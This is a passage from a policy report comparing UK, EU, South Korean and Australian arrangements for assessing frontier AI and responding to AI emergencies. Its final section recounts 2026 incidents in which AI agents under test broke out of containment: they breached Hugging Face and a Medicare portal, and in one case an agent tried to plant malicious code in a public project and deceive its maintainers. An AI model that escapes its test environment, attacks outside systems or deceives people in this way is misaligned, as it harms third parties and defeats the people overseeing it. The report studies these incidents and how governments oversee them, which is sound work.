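Britain assigns serious risks to lead departments. The UK government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* makes each lead department responsible for ensuring that response and recovery plans exist. The Cabinet Office supports the lead department. In an acute emergency, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

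The government does not appear to have published a plan for an AI emergency or named a department to lead the response. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government for a loss of control over AI. The written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), cited AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no mechanism or department.

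The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that in October AISI and the NCSC were looking at how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies it has planned for. A secret plan may exist, but it was probably incomplete, since officials were still studying the question.

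The Cabinet Office would most likely take charge, at least at first. When it is unclear who should lead, it advises the Prime Minister on which department to choose and coordinates the response in the meantime, according to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. It has also been responsible for AI policy since July, so it could reasonably recommend itself as the lead department.

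If a fault in a widely used AI agent disrupted hospitals, banks and power stations on the same morning, the health department, the Treasury and the energy department would each have a claim to lead the response. The official inquiry into COVID-19 had recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies this broad. *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) reports that the government kept the model but gave the Cabinet Office a larger coordinating role in such emergencies. This settles who would bring the departments together, but not who writes the AI plan beforehand or runs the drills.

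An attack on a single organisation is simpler to respond to. On 28 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, said it had taken services offline after a cyberattack. It was working with the NCSC to find the cause, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Burnham later told MPs that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, although investigators had not established who was responsible. The DWP and the NCSC could start work without settling whether AI was involved.

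UK officials would have more trouble handling an emergency if the response depended on an AI developer. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 puts duties on the organisations that respond to local emergencies. *The Little Amber Book*, the UK government's summary of its crisis guidance, lists utilities and transport companies among them, but AI developers fall into neither category. The act also lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, but these are a last resort, and no government used them in the act's first two decades. They would also be hard to enforce against an American company whose servers are abroad.

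The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, instead wants the government to have a specific power to demand information from AI companies in an emergency, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A court could enforce such an order against a company's British business even if its computers were in the United States. But restricting access within Britain would not stop an agent already running abroad, so the government would still need American help.

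### How findings reach ministers

AISI can reach ministers by briefing them directly or by contributing to the government's regular risk assessments, which guide emergency planning. The direct route is much better documented.

On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of advanced AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that, on the current path, AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

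Burnham acted on the day of publication. Speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He proposed international agreement on four guardrails:

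- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The letter was not the only cause. The DWP had disclosed the cyberattack two days earlier, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same day. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". AISI had published its alarming Mythos Preview result more than seven months before, under the previous Prime Minister, and Burnham had been in office for four months. An evaluator with easy access to a Prime Minister may still not get attention until something else makes the subject urgent.

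AISI was highly uncertain about the pace, but Burnham conveyed less of that uncertainty when he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". A politician may reasonably act on an uncertain warning, and publication let readers compare the two statements. But the Prime Minister decided whether to publish the letter, and a less receptive one could have kept it private. Ministers do not control everything the public learns, because AISI also publishes test results itself. However, no law requires AISI to publish or ministers to reply.

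The route into risk planning is harder to follow. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cabinet Office written answer, Jarvis (2026) said that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden event. The government analysed such risks in a separate document. DSIT also kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

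The choice of category matters because the lead-department rule applies to the risks in the classified assessment. If loss of control had been recorded only in DSIT's register, it might never have had a lead department with a duty to plan for it. The next edition of the public register, in July 2026, added seven risks, including several cyber threats, and the government said AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common (Defence Online, 2026). AISI's tests support that judgement, but the government has not publicly attributed any change in the register to a particular test.

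The same problem arises with an earlier warning. In April 2026, the month of the Mythos Preview result, ministers and the NCSC warned business leaders in a letter that new AI models could find software weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find, according to IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026). AISI's test may well have prompted the letter, but the timing is the only evidence. If the government cited the relevant test whenever it changed a risk entry or issued a warning, outsiders could judge how much influence AISI has.

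### Cooperation and its price

Companies have little to fear from AISI because it cannot fine them or stop a launch. Their cooperation gives AISI's staff experience they could not get elsewhere, which improves later tests. A Meta executive told a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026 that AISI was "a global thought leader" in technical AI governance, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Meta has a reason to praise a tester that cannot regulate it, so AISI's pre-release access to Mythos and Fable is better evidence that developers respect its work.

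Voluntary access is also vulnerable to US government decisions. The Cabinet Office said that AISI's autumn evaluations followed work with leading developers and the US government. If American officials told a company not to share a model, a British law requiring access might not overcome their objection. It would still give AISI more leverage with companies that were merely reluctant.

Critics also object that AISI belongs to a department that promotes AI. This was true at DSIT, and the move to the Cabinet Office did not remove the problem. The new AI Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Narayan leads the Taskforce and is also a minister in the business department. A finding that delayed a popular model could therefore be unwelcome to the minister who speaks for AISI.

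The conflict is milder than at the US Atomic Energy Commission because AISI licenses nothing. Political pressure could affect what it tests or publishes but could not produce an unsafe approval. Since November, there could also be pressure for more alarming results, because a Prime Minister who has warned of a tipping point may prefer findings that support him. AISI has little protection from pressure in either direction, since Burnham moved it without passing a law and a successor could close it without one.

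AISI is also taking on work beyond measurement. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopt them, AISI could be both writing the standards and judging whether models meet them. Burnham could avoid this by having another body approve the final standards and leaving AISI to explain what its tests can measure.

### The call for a single regulator

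On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British law mostly applies once someone uses an AI system, leaving users rather than designers responsible. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a dangerous one, and AISI has no statutory power. The committee wants the law to attach heavier duties to riskier systems.

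The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. According to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, it would also have authority to test systems before they reached the market and to withdraw risky ones. Britain's current testing body has no such powers. The regulator would combine assessment with much of the policy preparation and part of the emergency response.

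Existing regulators had asked for something less ambitious. In February the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the committee that they would prefer a coordinating body, because specialists in each sector know best how people use AI there. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, and its chair named money as the greatest obstacle. The regulators' preference is unsurprising, since they would lose influence to a new body, but Ludlam and colleagues also worry that a single regulator would lack specialist knowledge.

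Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which nobody would leave without a dedicated regulator. The comparison works better for models than for their uses. A health regulator can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays, but none of the 13 regulators can examine a frontier model before release. Parliament could give that one job to a new regulator, let it require developers to give AISI's testers access, and leave the sector regulators in charge of uses.

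This narrower design would not address all the committee's concerns. The committee's report focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and the government ended AISI's work on bias in 2025. To deal with these problems, either the sector regulators would need more money or the new regulator would need its own experts.

The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. Privacy International campaigns for such a law and gave evidence to the inquiry, but ministers' other statements are consistent with its account. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September the government declined to support a separate bill from Sobel to ban superintelligent AI, though it was exploring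 narrower measures. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without committing to an AI bill.

The closest thing to new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office said in October that it would explore adding protection against loss of control and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. AISI might have to file such reports itself, since some of its tests reached the live internet in 2026. But if the reporting duty covered only hospitals and utilities, the government would learn of a failure only after it had reached them. To learn of failures inside a developer's laboratory, the government would have to extend the duty to developers, whom Burnham has so far only asked to be transparent.

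## The European Union and South Korea: the division written into law

The European Union and South Korea both set out their arrangements for advanced AI in statutes, which no minister or president can change alone. The EU's AI Act assigns most of the work on frontier models to one office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names a presidential council for strategy, a policy centre and a safety institute, and assigns enforcement to the science ministry.

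| Job | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing frontier models | AI Office, advised by a scientific panel | AI Safety Institute |
| Preparing policy | Commission, including the AI Office | Presidential council, AI Policy Center and science ministry |
| Enforcing the rules on frontier models | AI Office | Science ministry |
| Leading in an AI emergency | Nobody named in the AI Act | Nobody named in the AI Basic Act |

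### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has no separate legal existence. A definition that accompanies Article 90 of the AI Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. EU food law, by contrast, gave assessment to a separate body, the European Food Safety Authority.

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

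A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the incident reports. After becoming aware of an incident, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

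The Office usually begins by asking a provider for documents and explanations. The provider risks a fine if its answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or, under the Act, appoint outside experts to do so. Blocking an evaluation is a separate ground for a fine, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

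The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, roughly equal to a month of fines at the highest daily rate in the American AI Kill Switch Act.

A developer must send its incident reports to the office that can fine it, which is the weakness that people who favour a body that collects information but has no powers warn about. The Commission has partly compensated by opening other channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can report a provider anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. But the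 general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so a hospital patient harmed by a faulty model could not use it to complain about the developer.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act partly separates assessment from enforcement through a panel of 60 independent scientists, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. They serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, according to the Commission. The panel advises on how to evaluate models and on which models pose a systemic risk.

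The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" such a risk, which is a low standard of evidence. But at least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the implementing rules. With all 60 seats filled, a majority is 31 votes. The rules require a majority because an alert may have consequences for the provider, according to another Springlex (2025) extract.

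The majority could be hard to assemble quickly. If only 40 members could read the evidence and vote within a day, 31 of them (78%) would have to vote in favour. A subgroup of specialists could warn the Office informally in the meantime, but the Office would have no formal alert to respond to.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after the panel issues an alert, but it must first inform the AI Board, where the national governments sit. The Commission can therefore decline to act, and the wording leaves unclear whether the Board would be told of an alert the Commission chose not to pursue. Requiring the Office to send every alert to the Board the day it arrives, and to answer each alert in writing by a fixed date, would close this gap without giving the panel any power over companies.

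The panel is only partly independent of the Commission. Its members have other jobs, so they do not depend on it for income, but the Commission selects them and decides whether to renew their terms. Some members also come from organisations that need developers' cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for the companies that make them. The members' published declarations of interest help outsiders judge such cases.

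The panel has also moved closer to enforcement. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission notice from November 2026, says that members contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good use of their expertise, since an official who does not know how a model escapes a test environment may ask the wrong questions. But scientists who helped write an inquiry are less well placed to say later that it failed to address the main issue. The panel could reduce this problem by having some members draft the questions and others review the conclusions.

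### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Until August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. In the spring OpenAI gave it access to a new model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about the risks of Mythos, reportedly because of short notice. A Commission spokesman told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the Office would ensure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

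On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The developers' duties had begun a year earlier, but the Commission could now compel answers and punish breaches. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible at 36 people, far fewer than the British AISI's technical staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his law firm represents model providers in the EU and he quotes the title of the request. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In another, it asked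 more than 30 companies about copyright and the training-data summaries they had failed to publish.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems were more pointed. According to The Financial Express, both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before the powers began. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient. In October the Office formally asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

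The dispute over whether the Act covers these events may matter more than the answers. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption extends to agents that escape during a test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply while a model is being tested but do apply if it gets out and affects the EU market. The Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, which supports the Commission's reading. But the drafters were presumably thinking of deliberate trials with the public, and a court may hesitate to extend the phrase to an accident.

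Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggests a second legal route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Its unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said on 4 December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, a compulsory evaluation or a fine against a model provider.

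In September a spokesman had said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is uncertain whether the Commission could do this well, because it has more legal authority than technical capacity. In July its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised a secure platform for testing models' cyber capabilities by the end of 2026 and more evaluation capacity by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then the Office will probably rely heavily on outside experts or on the developers' own tests.

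### Whether the EU has a plan for an AI emergency

No EU body appears to have published an emergency plan for advanced AI. The AI Act does not require one, although the 2002 food law required the Commission to draw up a general plan for food crises. In remarks on the July action plan, Virkkunen discussed access to models, software flaws and European AI companies, but did not mention an emergency plan or an official who would take charge.

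The EU has general emergency arrangements that would help. A 2025 blueprint for large cyberattacks sets out how national authorities and EU bodies should work together, and a network called EU-CyCLONe connects the national officials who manage such crises. The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre is staffed around the clock and sends help after disasters. These arrangements could deal with the damage from an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, but none was set up to decide within an hour whether a model should be switched off.

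The AI Office would have to make that decision with powers designed for a slower process. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models, as passed in 2024, have no emergency procedure like the one in food law that lets the Commission act provisionally. In an obvious emergency, a developer would probably cooperate before anyone invoked the Act. If it refused, the Office would have to build a legal case while the damage continued.

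The simplest improvement would be to extend the cyber blueprint to cover loss of control, name a duty officer at the AI Office and run an exercise with the largest developers. These steps need no new law, although a provisional power to restrict a model for a few days would.

### South Korea's three bodies

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, merging 19 bills into one (OECD, 2026). According to a contents list attributed to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), each of the three bodies has its own article: Article 7 covers the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, Article 11 the AI Policy Center, and Article 12 the AI Safety Institute.

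The council is the highest of the three. The President chairs it, and most of its members come from the private sector so that industry can help drive policy, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The council began in September 2024 as the National AI Committee. A year later the government issued a regulation replacing it with a stronger body, and parliament wrote the change into the Act afterwards, according to MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. The law did little to restrain the executive's reorganisation.

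The other two bodies come under the science ministry. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* says the Act called on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the centre, which supports policy development, and the institute, which studies safety risks. The minister therefore chooses where the centre is based. The institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that also develops AI technology. The Act guarantees neither body a fixed budget, so both depend on the government's annual spending plans.

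The ministry itself enforces the safety duties. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, so a developer could have such duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

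If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents, send investigators and order the company to stop or correct the breach. A company that defies the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The EU's €15 million is several hundred times as much. The Korean fine would make little financial difference to the largest developers, although they may still obey to protect their reputation and their relations with the government. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

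The same ministry is also supposed to help the industry grow. The Act has 17 articles on developing AI technology and fostering the industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. This count is a crude measure, since one strong duty can outweigh many subsidies. Later changes to the Act are better evidence of its emphasis on growth. All three articles parliament has inserted since 2024 are in the chapter on promotion, and DigitalToday describes the January 2026 amendments mainly as support for start-ups, public-sector demand and people who struggle to use AI.

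*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that the presidential body should set strategy and allocate resources but lose its power to dictate regulatory changes. The ministries with the relevant expertise would write the rules for medical AI, finance and self-driving cars. This is sensible for those uses, because a health ministry knows more about hospitals than a presidential council does. For frontier models, the relevant ministry is the science ministry, so the proposal would give the department that promotes the industry more control over the rules.

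The Act has no article on emergencies. Under South Korea's general disaster law, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety coordinates the national response, while each ministry handles disasters in its own field. When a data-centre fire in October 2022 cut off KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, the science ministry led the response. It would probably also lead if a faulty model disrupted online services. But an AI-assisted biological attack would involve the health and security authorities, and the Act does not say who would be in charge.

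### One incident report in Brussels and in Seoul

Suppose an American developer sells the same model in Europe and South Korea, where online retailers use it to run shopping agents. One Monday, agents in both places break into delivery companies' computers to look for faster routes, and they wipe the records they find. Medicines arrive late at several hospitals, but nobody has died.

In Europe, a separate directive on network security requires the delivery company to send an early warning to its national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours. The directive does not require the authority to tell the AI Office. Under the code of practice, the developer has five days from when it learns of the attack to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the retailer takes three days to tell the developer, the report may not arrive until the following Tuesday.

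The Office can then ask for the agents' logs, consult the panel, and evaluate the model after consulting the Board. If the developer does not fix the problem, the Commission can require it to restrict the model, and can fine the developer after giving it a chance to respond. The Act sets no deadline for the Office for any of these steps. Hugging Face and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July, and it was still assessing their replies 126 days later, on 4 December.

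In South Korea, the delivery company must report the break-in within 24 hours to the science ministry or the internet security agency under it. The science ministry is also in charge of AI, so the warning reaches it by Tuesday morning, possibly a week before the AI Office hears. This is odd, because South Korea's law is the more divided of the two. The ministry hears early because it is responsible for cybersecurity, not because of the AI Basic Act.

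The AI Basic Act sets no deadline for the developer to report the incident itself, because Article 32 requires only a system for handling incidents and an account of the results. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand records through the representative that large foreign companies must appoint. The ministry would probably ask the Safety Institute to find out why the agents behaved as they did, but the Act does not give the institute its own right to the developer's records. The institute would send its findings to the ministry, which would decide whether to order a correction. Any change to the rules would come later, through the policy centre, the ministry and the council.

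If a developer has met every duty in the Act and its model is still dangerous, the ministry might have nothing to correct, because Article 40 concerns breaches. The EU can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk even without a breach, once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

### How much the legal structure changes

South Korea's separation gives the Safety Institute little real independence. The institute works inside a laboratory that develops AI, depends on money the government controls, and reports to a ministry with a duty to promote the industry. On the four degrees of separation, it is closer to a unit with its own manager than to a separate agency. Unlike the American and British testing bodies, it has a role in law that no one can remove without parliament's agreement, though the minister could still cut its staff while leaving that role in place.

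Parliament could protect the institute without moving it by giving its director a fixed term, requiring it to publish its findings with dangerous details removed, and letting it request records directly from developers. The science ministry has already opened a review of the Act to outside suggestions, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, so these modest reforms could be proposed there.

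Having one office seems to have helped the EU with the first steps. The Office sent formal requests about three weeks after it gained its powers, without needing another agency's permission. The work has been delayed since then because the unit is small, the companies' voluntary documents were inadequate, and the legal question is new. A separate assessor would not have solved any of these problems, and might have left the unit even shorter of staff by competing for the same experts.

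The argument over testing is the clearest example of the risk that one office's mistake will affect several decisions. The same office decides how far the Act reaches, what to ask and whether the answers are good enough. If it misreads the research exemption, nobody outside the Commission has the authority to correct it until a company goes to court, perhaps years later. The panel can catch scientific mistakes, but its members are mostly scientists and have no special authority on the law.

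Political interests could also affect the Office's judgement. Virkkunen is responsible for enforcing the rules on American developers, and she also wants Europe to build its own frontier models. A finding against OpenAI could help its European competitors, while President Trump's complaints that the EU targets American companies give the Commission a reason to be lenient. These opposing pressures do not necessarily cancel out. The Commission could answer suspicions of bias in either direction by appointing outside experts to evaluate the models and publishing their conclusions before it decides on a penalty.

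It is too early to say how either system performs when a finding is unwelcome. The EU's powers are four months old. South Korea's Act has been in force for less than a year, and its fines are suspended. Neither government has publicly overruled its scientific advisers on a frontier model or ordered a developer to withdraw one.

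## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of government response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside organisations in at least three incidents that involved governments. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website in June. In July they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents under test by Britain's AISI targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

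| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | 18 June | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | AISI, on 28 July |
| Who told a government | OpenAI briefed the European Commission by 31 July; unclear for the US | OpenAI, on 10 September | AISI is part of the government |
| Who investigated | Both companies; METR and Redwood at OpenAI's request | OpenAI, then six Australian bodies | AISI, with an outside review planned |
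| Who decided what to change | OpenAI | OpenAI and the Australian government | AISI |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, according to its August technical report (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out, based on a talk it gave at a security conference. OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

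Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. If OpenAI had been required to report such near misses, officials might have heard of the problem before the attack, though they would still have needed someone who could recognise its importance.

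The main outside investigation came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact the report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. METR took no payment for the work.

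OpenAI limited the independence of METR and Redwood's investigation mainly by setting its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents worked together, but not judge whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner or warned others faster.

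The limit mattered because, when both reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI's security team had already known about another incident, the Australian breach, for two weeks. OpenAI waited another 15 days to tell Australia. Without the limit, investigators might have asked what else the agents had done in June. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

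Governments mostly reacted to what the companies disclosed. Members of Congress responded with a shutdown bill in July, and the European Commission responded with formal questions in October. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe, but no US agency appears to have published its own findings. The cyber review board would have been an obvious candidate to investigate, but the Trump administration had dismissed its members.

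### The Medicare portal

On 18 June US time (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not notice the breach.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. The delays add up to three months, counted in Australian dates.

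| Period | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Australia has recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | 19 June to 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach no later than 12 August, so the company may have known about it for slightly longer than 29 days. Press accounts often say Australia heard 84 days after the breach, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

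OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the message about 35 hours later. On 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and electronic intelligence. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived.

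Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading the company's email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*. It was reasonable for the agency to check the tip before alarming ministers, since anyone can write to a public inbox. But the email came from a leading AI developer and offered a briefing, so a phone call could have settled whether it was genuine.

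Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI on 24 September. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. Kwon also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

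Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had reported a more recent breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours because it now monitored models in real time during training. This suggests that much of the 83-day delay was avoidable, although one quick report made under intense public scrutiny does not show how the company will act when there is less scrutiny.

Australia already had a body for each of the three functions:

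- **Assessment:** the AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Services Australia's own security staff assessed the flaw in the portal.
- **Policy:** the Office of AI, which Albanese set up in July to coordinate national policy, as Computer Weekly reported.
- **Response:** Services Australia for its own systems, with the Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

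The government then brought all of them together in a rapid review run by the Prime Minister's department. The group had the necessary knowledge, but it included Services Australia, whose own slowness was at issue in the incident. The government released the 18 recommendations on 10 November but not the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how frankly the review dealt with those nine days.

Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. Another recommendation is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.

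The government also plans a new AI safety regulator, which would evaluate models and impose penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The legislation is due in 2027. It would give assessment and enforcement to one body, and the AI Safety Institute's remaining role is unclear. The institute could test models on the regulator's behalf, or test them separately with fewer powers.

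### When the assessor causes the incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, so the monitoring had missed it for up to three days.

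AISI then had to report on its own mistake. An assessor in this position may lose developers' trust if it looks careless, so it has a reason to say little or to blame the model for what was partly a fault in the test. It may also be tempted to exaggerate, because an alarming result makes its work look more necessary. Outsiders therefore had reason to suspect AISI of either playing down the incident or exaggerating it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were publicity stunts for the developers' tools.

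AISI handled most of this well. It had published its report by 5 August, eight days after the alert. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, and helped remove what the agents had left there. It also contacted other affected people and organisations. It admitted that it had given the agents open internet access without telling them what was off limits, had failed to reconsider that access quickly enough as models improved, and had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agents to have no legitimate solution.

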